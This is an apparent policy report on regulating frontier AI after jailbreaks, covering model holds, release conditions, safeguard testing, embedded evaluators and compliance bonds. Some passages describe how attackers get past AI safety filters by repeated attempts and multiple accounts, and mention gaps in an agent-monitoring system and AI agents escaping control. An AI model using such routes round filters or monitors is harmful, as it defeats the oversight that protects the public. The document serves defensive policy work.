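The rule is still right for deciding whether to hold one model, because withdrawing that model achieves very little if the same technique gets the same dangerous help from every other model. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, published by a bug-bounty programme for AI, instead gives a high score to techniques that work everywhere, since 40% of the score depends on how many developers and models a technique affects. That makes sense for deciding which fixes the industry needs most urgently.

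Suppose a security firm in Oslo finds a way to make Heron, the hypothetical model developed by Alder, identify flaws in the controllers that run water pumps. The authority's testers report:

| Criterion | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Heron finds serious flaws in 12 of 20 controllers; the best rival manages 2 | High |
| Breadth | The technique works on three manufacturers' controllers but not on other targets | Medium |
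| Ease of weaponization | A skilled user needs about 40 attempts for each success | Low |
| Discoverability | The firm worked on it for four months and told only Alder and the authority | Zero |

These ratings would support a partial hold. Alder could block questions about industrial controllers while it trains a better filter, and everyone could keep using Heron for other work. If someone posted the technique online, the discoverability rating would rise to the maximum, and a full hold until the filter was ready would be easier to defend. If a rival released a model two months later that also found flaws in 12 controllers, the capability gain would fall to zero and the hold would lose its purpose, even though Heron had not changed.

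### When does a hold pay?

The criteria rank jailbreaks, but they leave out what a hold costs. A rough calculation can include it. A hold is worth its cost on a given day if

r × a × L > c

where *r* is the chance of serious misuse that day, *a* is the share of that misuse the hold would prevent, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *c* is the cost of a day without the model. The following figures are invented, with L fixed at $10 billion:

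| Situation | a | c per day | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals offer attackers nearly the same help | 0.2 | $20 million | 1% |
| No rival comes close | 0.8 | $20 million | 0.25% |
| No rival comes close, and defenders keep access, which halves the cost | 0.8 | $10 million | 0.125% |
| The authority holds five comparable models at once | 0.8 | $100 million | 1.25% |

A 1% daily chance of a $10 billion disaster adds up to about a one-in-six chance over 18 days, and to near certainty over a year. An official who holds a model that has close rivals has to believe the danger is that great. With a = 0.8, the required chance over 18 days is only about 4%.

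When rival models can do the same thing, attackers switch to them, and the share prevented, *a*, falls. Krikorian cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Around the week of the June order, Chinese developers released two capable coding models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, that anyone could download. Holding every comparable model would raise *a* again, but the table shows that the extra cost can cancel the benefit.

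Some critics would put *a* below zero. If a hold hampers defenders more than attackers, it makes successful attacks more likely, and no value of *r* can justify it. Whether holds do this is the main factual disagreement between the security experts who opposed the June order and the officials who issued it. Access for defenders matters partly because it keeps *a* from falling, as well as reducing *c*.

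The daily chance of misuse, *r*, is hard to estimate because serious misuse is rare and attackers hide what they know. A model would have to be in use for about 300 days without a disaster before anyone could rule out a daily chance of 1% with 95% confidence, and for about 1,200 days to rule out 0.25%. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so officials have to rely on tests and judgement. Developers can help by searching their records for signs that attackers already use the technique.

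A very large *L* changes the result. If a model could help someone cause a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a daily chance of 0.01% would justify a hold even with a = 0.2. Such cases are the best argument for having the power at all. The argument is also easy to abuse, because an official can justify almost any hold by imagining a big enough disaster. The authority should therefore have to show how this particular model would help cause the loss.

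Uncertainty is a better reason for a short hold than for a long one. In the first few days, testers can reproduce the jailbreak and compare other models, so the hold provides information as well as protection. After that, uncertainty justifies the hold less, because the authority has had time to reduce it.

The calculation can also justify ending a hold in several ways. A fix can lower *r*, and *a* can fall when equally capable rivals arrive. Owners of vulnerable systems can lower *L* by repairing them, and one official said in June that this was the aim.

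### Deadlines for drugs and imports

US law already has detailed rules for stopping a product while officials investigate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put a clinical trial on hold if, for example, patients face an unreasonable risk, and US Customs can detain goods at the border. The drug rules below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). The customs rules come from the 1994 U.S. Code, and the current Code has the same deadline for a final decision.

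| | FDA clinical hold | Customs detention |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The FDA tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious risk | Customs decides within 5 working days whether to release or detain the goods |
| Reasons | A brief explanation with the order, and a written one within 30 days | A notice within 5 working days of the decision, giving the specific reason and the expected length |
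| Deadline for a decision | 30 days after the company submits a complete response | 30 days after the goods arrive for examination |
| If the agency stays silent | The hold continues | The law treats the goods as refused, so the importer can protest |
| Challenge | The company asks the FDA to reconsider | A protest to Customs, then a court |

The FDA can impose a complete or partial hold. A partial hold can allow some of a company's trials to continue, and it can let patients stay on a drug if stopping would endanger them. The FDA may also stop a trial because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. An equivalent rule for AI would let the authority hold a model if its developer refused to let testers examine it, so that developers would gain nothing by hiding a danger.

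Congress set the FDA's 30-day deadline for answering a company, according to a 1998 FDA notice. If the FDA misses the deadline, the company still may not resume the trial, so the deadline puts pressure on officials without putting patients at risk.

Silence from Customs does not release the goods either, but the importer can protest it. If Customs also fails to answer the protest within 30 days, the law treats the protest as denied, and the importer can go to the Court of International Trade. Unless Customs proves there that it had good cause for the delay, the court must grant a remedy, which may be the release of the goods. The importer may wait about 60 days before it can go to court, more than three times as long as the whole June hold.

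Customs must also list its planned tests and any information that would speed up the decision. On request, it must share its results in enough detail for the importer to repeat the tests. The duty to give reasons can still become a formality. In a case before the U.S. Court of International Trade, the only reason on a detention notice was "[f]urther analysis needed". Lutnick's letter had a similar weakness.

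Under the customs timetable, Anthropic would have received a specific reason by about June 22. The FDA's timetable allows thirty days, which is a long time for a product that people already use every day, and the Commerce Department could have withdrawn the order on June 30 without ever giving a full written explanation.

### Rules for holding an AI model

An authority should normally warn the developer and discuss the problem before imposing a hold, as the FDA does. This need not take long, because a developer can block a jailbreak technique or withdraw a model within hours. The authority could skip the warning if it had evidence that attackers were already using the jailbreak or that the possible harm was irreversible.

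The order should name the behaviour that caused concern and state what would end the hold. Five working days later, the developer should get a full explanation and the results of the comparison with other models. The customs standard, under which the importer can repeat the tests, suits AI well because Alder has to reproduce a jailbreak to fix it.

Some evidence has to stay secret, because publishing a jailbreak helps attackers and publishing an intelligence report may expose its source. Alder's security staff need the jailbreak itself, but the public needs only its severity rating and a general description. If the authority relies on intelligence that it won't show Alder, a judge and an independent technical expert should see it. Otherwise an official could prevent Alder from challenging a weak case by classifying the evidence.

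Defenders should keep access from the first day of a hold unless they are the source of the danger. In June they waited two weeks for access. The authority could prepare in advance a list of hospitals, power companies, security firms and the volunteers who maintain important open-source software. It should publish the criteria for joining, because a secret list would let officials reward favoured companies. A list of only large firms would leave out many of the people Krikorian considers most in need of help.

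The hardest choice is what should happen when the authority misses its deadline. The drug and customs rules both keep the product off the market, with good reason, since an official's delay doesn't make a dangerous product safe. But a hold on a popular model causes large losses every day, and the reason for it can disappear as rivals catch up. For most models, therefore, a hold should expire after about two weeks unless the authority renews it with written findings based on current tests. The two weeks should start only when the developer has given testers the access they need, so that it can't outlast the hold by stalling.

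Automatic release would be reckless where a model might help someone make a biological weapon, since one mistake could do more harm than years of lost use. In such cases, a missed deadline should send the matter straight to a judge while the hold continues.

The developer should be able to appeal as soon as the order arrives. A court can check whether the authority reproduced the finding, compared other models and considered a narrower hold, though it can't be expected to test a model itself. The authority should have to prove its case, as Customs must when it has delayed too long. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, most court review would have to wait for a final order, which could take 45 days. At $20 million a day, Alder and its customers would lose $900 million in that time.

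## What conditions can be set on safeguards, access and monitoring?

An authority that lifts a hold before it is sure a model is safe can attach operating conditions, which limit how the developer runs the model after release. These can cover the model's safeguards, who can use it and what records the developer keeps. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in June 2026 under one such condition, which limited access to a list of customers it had discussed with the US government.

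### The staged release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 consists of three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. On June 24, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the release to go first to a short list of trusted partners. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

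The preview opened on June 26 to roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Press reports said the government had approved these customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a process in which it supplied names and officials gave feedback. Altman, however, had told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

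No licensing law backed the government's request, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that Trump's executive order of June 2 disclaims any authority to require preclearance. The executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, but they had not finished it when OpenAI was ready to launch. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier gave it good reason to agree.

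CAISI tested the models further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said that Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part in the approval process, and that reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the administration then permitted a wider release. OpenAI opened all three models to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

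OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company accepted the delay as the best route to a general release. OpenAI had a commercial interest in selling the model, but people with no stake in the company also objected. Representative Trahan complained that appointees were choosing the users with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. A company left off the list had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal, and it might not have known whom to ask because two White House offices and two departments were involved.

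### Approved users

Limiting access to a list of approved customers keeps anonymous attackers away from a model while its safeguards are new. The developer enforces the list through its accounts, and the authority can check enforcement by comparing the list with the developer's access records. However, the list names organisations rather than the employees who use the model, so an attacker who steals an employee's password or works for an approved company gets the same access as the organisation's other users.

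Lists also become impractical as they grow. Officials can discuss 20 names in an afternoon, but not millions of users. A preview without incidents is weak evidence that a general release will be safe, because 20 selected partners have little reason to attack the model, while some members of the public will try. The authority therefore learns more from a preview if skilled testers also attack the safeguards, as OpenAI invited them to do with GPT-5.6.

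### A technical fix that can be tested

A technical fix removes a particular danger and leaves the rest of the model available. For Fable 5, the fix was a filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's post does not give the number of trials behind that figure, and a regulator would need it.

Suppose a filter fails on a share *p* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks all of *n* attempts is

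(1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter fails to block 1% of attempts, the chance that it blocks 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a filter blocks all 300 attempts in a test, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

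| True failure rate | Chance of passing 300 trials without a failure | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 10% |

The middle column shows that a filter with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the rate the condition allows, would fail this test almost four times out of five. A longer test is fairer to developers. If the authority runs 1,000 trials and allows up to four failures, a filter with a 1% failure rate still has less than a 5% chance of passing, but the 0.5% filter's chance doubles to 44%.

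Now suppose the authority wants to release Heron after the Oslo firm's discovery about water-pump controllers. A promise by Alder to "maintain strong safeguards" would be useless, because nobody could show that Alder had broken it. A better condition would read:

- Heron must not help users find exploitable flaws in industrial controllers.
- The authority's testers make 1,000 attempts, which Alder has not seen, on the exact version that Alder will release. Heron passes if no more than four succeed.
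- Heron must also answer at least 950 of 1,000 ordinary maintenance questions collected from water companies.
- Alder tells the authority before it changes the model or the filter, and the authority may repeat the test.

The maintenance questions are included because Alder could otherwise pass the attack test by blocking everything about pumps. Anthropic's new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often, and OpenAI warned that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 might interrupt legitimate security work. OpenAI's system can also pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, so some users wait longer. Without a limit on wrongly refused requests, a regulator that worries only about attacks will keep pushing for safeguards that block or delay legitimate users.

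The condition should also limit retakes. A filter with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test by luck. If Alder could take a fresh test ten times without improving the filter, its chance of passing at least once would be about 40%.

### Attackers who adapt

This arithmetic applies only to attempts like those in the test. Three hundred slightly reworded versions of one request are closer to a single trial than to 300, and an attacker can try something the testers never thought of. Once someone finds a successful technique, it may work nearly every time, and other people can copy it. The same filter would then fail almost 100% of the time, rather than 1%, for anyone who has the technique.

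A developer can also train a filter on a fixed set of attacks until it blocks all of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that blocking only known attacks is not robust enough for a frontier model. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, it used over 700,000 GPU hours, roughly 1,000 AI chips running for a month, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It also hired outside experts to attack the model.

An authority can similarly require a jailbreak search of a certain size. For example, six skilled testers might get 80 hours each to attack Heron, changing their approach after every refusal. If they found nothing, that would show that finding a jailbreak probably takes a lot of work, but not how likely one is to exist. Fable 5 had been through a long search of this kind before Amazon's researchers found their narrow jailbreak. The authority therefore needs both tests, and needs to repeat the expert search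 after release as attackers learn.

### Identity checks and usage limits

A limit on attempts makes a good filter much more effective. Suppose Alder suspends any account after ten blocked requests about controllers. If the filter fails 1% of the time, an attacker has about a 10% chance of getting through before losing the account. But someone who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63%.

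Identity checks make it harder to open those ten accounts. They can also enforce rules about who may use a model, such as the June order's ban on foreign nationals. A passport check shows who opened the account but not who is typing. It also doesn't identify the end users when a customer builds the model into its own product. For instance, Alder can check the tax-software firm in Lyon, but only the firm can check the accountants who use its software. The authority could make Alder require such checks in its contracts and audit a sample of them.

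Usage limits also slow distillation, which requires many answers from the model. The developer's usage meters show whether it has kept to a limit, and an auditor can compare the meters with the developer's bills. A limit low enough to stop a patient attacker may also stop an honest customer with a large codebase to check, so it makes sense to allow higher limits for customers who accept stricter identity checks.

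### Logs and privacy

Logs let a developer notice attacks made up of requests that each look harmless. OpenAI reviews activity across an account when its systems flag something, because attackers and security professionals often ask about the same technical ideas. Reviewing a longer period makes it easier to tell the two groups apart, but means examining more conversations from people who have done nothing wrong.

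The length of storage also matters. Anthropic's 30-day retention period for Fable 5 would help it investigate a jailbreak from last week, but if an attacker spread the work over three months, most of the record could be deleted before anyone investigated. Even 30 days may be too long for a law firm or a hospital, since its prompts can contain clients' or patients' secrets. OpenAI is working with business customers on alternatives, including safety controls that customers operate themselves. These controls would keep private data with the customer, but they would be little use if the customer were the attacker.

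Reddie warns that such duties turn companies into gatekeepers, who must judge their users' intentions while having a commercial interest in keeping those users. The authority should be able to check that work without reading everyone's conversations. It could run test accounts that behave like attackers and measure how long Alder takes to notice them. It could also ask Alder for anonymous totals of blocked requests and suspended accounts, and for full records only in serious cases.

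### Incident reports

A reporting duty gives the authority a chance to act before a problem spreads, as long as the condition defines what counts as an incident. On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices cover "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. They also define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

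The definition would work poorly in a case like Fable 5. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed the agent to take it, so a jailbroken model that did what its user asked would not have caused a control incident. A release condition should therefore also cover successful jailbreaks and attempts to steal the model, with a reporting deadline for each. Alder might have 24 hours to report that someone was using a jailbreak in a real attack and a week to report a narrow one found by a researcher.

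Incident reporting fails if the developer does not notice an incident or has an interest in calling it minor. The European Commission, for example, learned of some agent escapes from the press. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could check the reports against them. The reporting condition should also cover near-misses, which are more common than disasters and give the authority more to learn from. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the federal guidance also recommends confirming that a problem is contained before agents resume work. An authority could make this a binding condition.

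### Early government testing

Testing before release can reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still change the model without withdrawing it from customers. But a test result applies only to the version tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the jailbreak and that outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

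Another weakness of the US framework for early testing is its secrecy. The White House finalised it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does stop them, American officials could lose the benefit of tests like the British one.

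CAISI is also small for the job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

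An agency with few resources depends heavily on the developer for access, computing power and explanations of the results. OpenAI's experts probably sped up the review of GPT-5.6 by answering questions in Washington, but their company also wanted the model approved. The agency can reduce this dependence by keeping its test questions secret, choosing which data it samples, and paying outside experts to repeat important tests.

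### Switching back to an older model

The authority could also require Alder to keep Heron's predecessor ready, so that Alder could move everyone to the older model if the authority reimposed the hold. Users would then lose an upgrade instead of the whole service, so an official who found a serious problem would have less reason to hesitate. This condition would not make Heron itself safer.

The older model might have the same flaw. Claude Opus 4.8, which already answers the requests that Fable 5's filter blocks, could find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, so switching to it would not have helped. The older model should therefore pass the same safety tests before anyone relies on it. Alder might also have reassigned the computers that ran the old model, and customers' software might give wrong results after the change. To find these two problems, the authority could require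 Alder to move 5% of its traffic to the older model for an hour every three months and report how long the change took and what broke.

### Evaluators inside the company

Many of these conditions depend on records that only the developer has. In September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies signed the voluntary White House accord later that month.

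Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, comes closer to the promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and tools similar to those used by Anthropic's risk assessors. METR does not accept payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies have given it free use of their models.

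OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six researchers | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
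| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before publishing what employees say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
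| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because they are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may speak to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the task that matters most for conditional release. So by late November, Anthropic had largely carried out its pledge with METR, while OpenAI had started a narrower pilot.

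Even METR's access at Anthropic has practical limits. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

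In an earlier pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI, and they found several weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. One weakness could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

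Redactions can remove the most important part of an evaluation. METR separately studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, which is a fair reason to keep some details from the public but not from a regulator bound by confidentiality. An authority that makes embedded evaluation a condition of release should choose the evaluator itself, get the full report, and require a second visit to check the company's fixes.

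## Can a bond make a developer keep the conditions?

When the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return in June 2026, the only sanction it kept in case the developer broke a promise was to issue a new order. An official might hesitate to do that over a small breach, because it would take the model away from every customer, including the people who use it to defend computer systems. A bond is a milder option, because the developer puts money at risk before the release and loses some or all of it if it breaks a stated condition, while the model keeps running.

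### How a bond works

The developer can deposit cash or pay a surety, usually a bank or an insurer, to guarantee the sum. Texas, for example, makes oil and gas producers promise to plug their wells. They can back that promise with a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Individual & Blanket Performance Bonds, Letters of Credit or Cash Deposits* (2005). If a producer breaks the promise, the surety pays the state and then demands the money back from the producer, so it is more like a loan's co-signer than an ordinary insurer.

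| | When the money is available | What makes it payable | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | After the authority has won its case and collected | A breach of the law | The developer, if it can still pay |
| Insurance | After the insurer accepts a claim | Harm that the policy covers | The insurer, and its customers through their premiums |
| Liability fund | Once enough companies have paid in | Harm to victims | Every company that contributes |
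| Bond | Before the release | A breach of a stated condition, even if nobody is hurt | The developer |

The daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act could quickly add up to more than any likely bond. But the government would have to collect them from a company that might dispute them for years or go bankrupt.

The conditions need careful drafting. Suppose Alder posts a $200 million bond before the authority releases Heron. Alder might lose $20 million for changing the filter without notice and the full amount for switching it off. It should lose nothing when a researcher finds a new jailbreak that gets past a properly maintained filter. Otherwise Alder would have a reason to hide jailbreaks that the authority needs to know about.

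### What AI law requires now

No regulator appears to have made a frontier AI developer post a bond, and neither the main federal bills nor the EU's AI Act seems to require one. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists new Illinois and New York laws on frontier developers' safety and transparency. Driverless cars are a partial exception. California lets companies that test them post a $5 million surety bond instead of buying insurance, but that money is for accident victims.

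Most proposals would instead change who pays after a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers liable for catastrophes even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. A catastrophe would include 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill does not require developers to prove in advance that they could pay. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability if it had published its safety plans, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

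AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes "catastrophe bonds", which regulators could make a condition of a licence. Despite the name, these work like insurance. Investors put money into a separate company, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose their money, which goes towards paying for the damage.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that amount for the uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a pool of $350 million to $500 million. Since the investors bear the loss, a developer paying a flat rate would have little reason to be careful. The proposal therefore ties each developer's rate to an independent safety score. That might encourage good practice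 in general, but it would not penalise Alder for breaking a particular promise about Heron unless the score reflected the breach.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that compulsory insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law also makes them liable. A company has little to insure against if nobody can sue it. A compliance bond avoids this problem because the developer owes the money for the breach itself.

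### The ZTE deposit

The Commerce Department has lifted a ban on a company in return for a deposit, though not in an AI case. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, admitted 380 export violations in a 2017 settlement. The department suspended a seven-year ban on supplying it with American technology, on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement. ZTE then told officials that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees responsible. It had actually paid them bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). The department activated the ban in April 2018.

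ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow at an American bank to get the ban lifted. The department ended the ban on July 13, shortly after the deposit arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lets the bureau take all or part of the $400 million "at BIS's discretion" and impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE breaks any condition during its ten-year probation. According to Lightwave's *ZTE back in business as Commerce technology ban suspended* (2018), ZTE gets the $400 million back when the ten years end if it complies.

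The 2017 settlement had also left $300 million of ZTE's penalty suspended, so the company had lied despite the threat of both a ban and a large payment. In 2018 the department took the money in advance and chose a team of monitors to check on ZTE in real time. A single case can't show whether either change improved ZTE's behaviour.

The department could also legally require a deposit from ZTE more easily than from an AI developer, because the deposit was part of a penalty for violations that ZTE had admitted. Lutnick had not accused Anthropic of breaking export law, so the department would probably have needed the company's agreement or a new statute to demand a similar sum.

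### How large must the bond be?

Suppose Alder could earn an extra $50 million by quietly weakening a filter that annoys its customers. Let *g* be that gain, *p* the chance that the authority detects the breach, and *B* the bond. The breach doesn't pay if

p × B ≥ g

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the bond must be at least $200 million. If Alder could otherwise earn 8% a year on the money, tying it up for 90 days costs about $3.9 million. The required bond changes sharply with the chance of detection:

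| Chance of detection | Bond needed to deter a $50 million gain | Cost of tying it up for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $2.0 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $3.9 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $9.9 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | $19.7 million |

Better monitoring can therefore replace a large part of the bond. An authority that can read Alder's logs and run its own secret tests can require a much smaller bond than one that relies on Alder's reports. The authority could also reduce the cost to Alder by paying interest on the deposit or accepting a surety's guarantee. Neither would weaken the incentive to comply, since Alder would still lose the full sum after a breach.

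The same formula shows how weak some existing penalties are. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). If a breach has a one-in-four chance of being detected, a fine of that size deters only breaches worth less than $250,000 to the developer.

*g* is difficult to estimate because Alder knows it much better than the authority does. The authority could estimate it from the customers who complained about the filter or left because of it. But if breaking a condition let Alder launch months before a rival and earn $2 billion, the bond would have to be $8 billion, which few companies could post. A bond is useful against ordinary corner-cutting, but it can't be the main protection when a developer thinks its future depends on breaking the rules.

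A bond also can't fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe. A $200 million bond would cover 2% of a $10 billion loss. Catastrophe bonds might cover more. An initial pool of $500 million would cover 5% of the loss, and AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow within years to $3 billion to $5 billion, which would cover up to half.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on bonds comes from oil and gas. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all producers to post security. From March 2002 the rule reached each firm when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that the state had assigned. Firms could not choose when they came under the rule, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare those that already had bonds with those that didn't yet. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives these results:

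| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Abandoned wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active rig | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |
| Share of firms leaving the industry in the year the rule took effect | Up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% |

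The output figure is especially reliable because it compares firms with and without bonds in the same month. The figures for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law passed, so something else might explain part of the change. A comparison with Louisiana, which had no such reform at the time, reduces the estimated effect on blowouts but does not eliminate it.

The bond worked partly by driving out bad operators. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Before the law, a small firm could cause more damage than it could pay for and then go bankrupt. Under the law, sureties charged such firms more, and some could no longer afford to operate.

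This is only partly encouraging for AI. The leading developers are more like the large drillers, which could already pay ordinary penalties and did not change their behavior. But even a very rich developer might, like the small drillers, be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to make it less severe. A bond of a few hundred million dollars would not change that, although it could make the company maintain the safeguards that make a disaster less likely.

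Texas also shows what happens when a government doesn't update bond amounts. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Statutes*, an operator with ten wells or fewer posts $25,000, and one with 100 or more posts $250,000. McFarland, a lawyer who blogs about oil and gas, writes that the state last revised these amounts in 1991. Plugging one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so plugging 100 wells would cost at least $2 million. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas held $565 million in bonds against clean-up costs of $37.9 billion. By April 2026 the state had over 12,000 abandoned wells without a solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow* (2026).

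Companies can also pass their duties to a poorer company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to lower-revenue firms, and that new owners were less likely to plug the wells they took over. Alder could similarly move Heron into a subsidiary with few assets. The authority should therefore keep Alder's bond until the new owner has posted its own.

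### Mines, ships and imported goods

American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but regulators have let some of them "self-bond", which means promising to pay without setting any money aside. In 2015 Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt with about $411 million of these promises in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million. A self-bond from an AI developer would also lose its value when the company got into financial trouble, which is when the company would be most tempted to cut safety spending.

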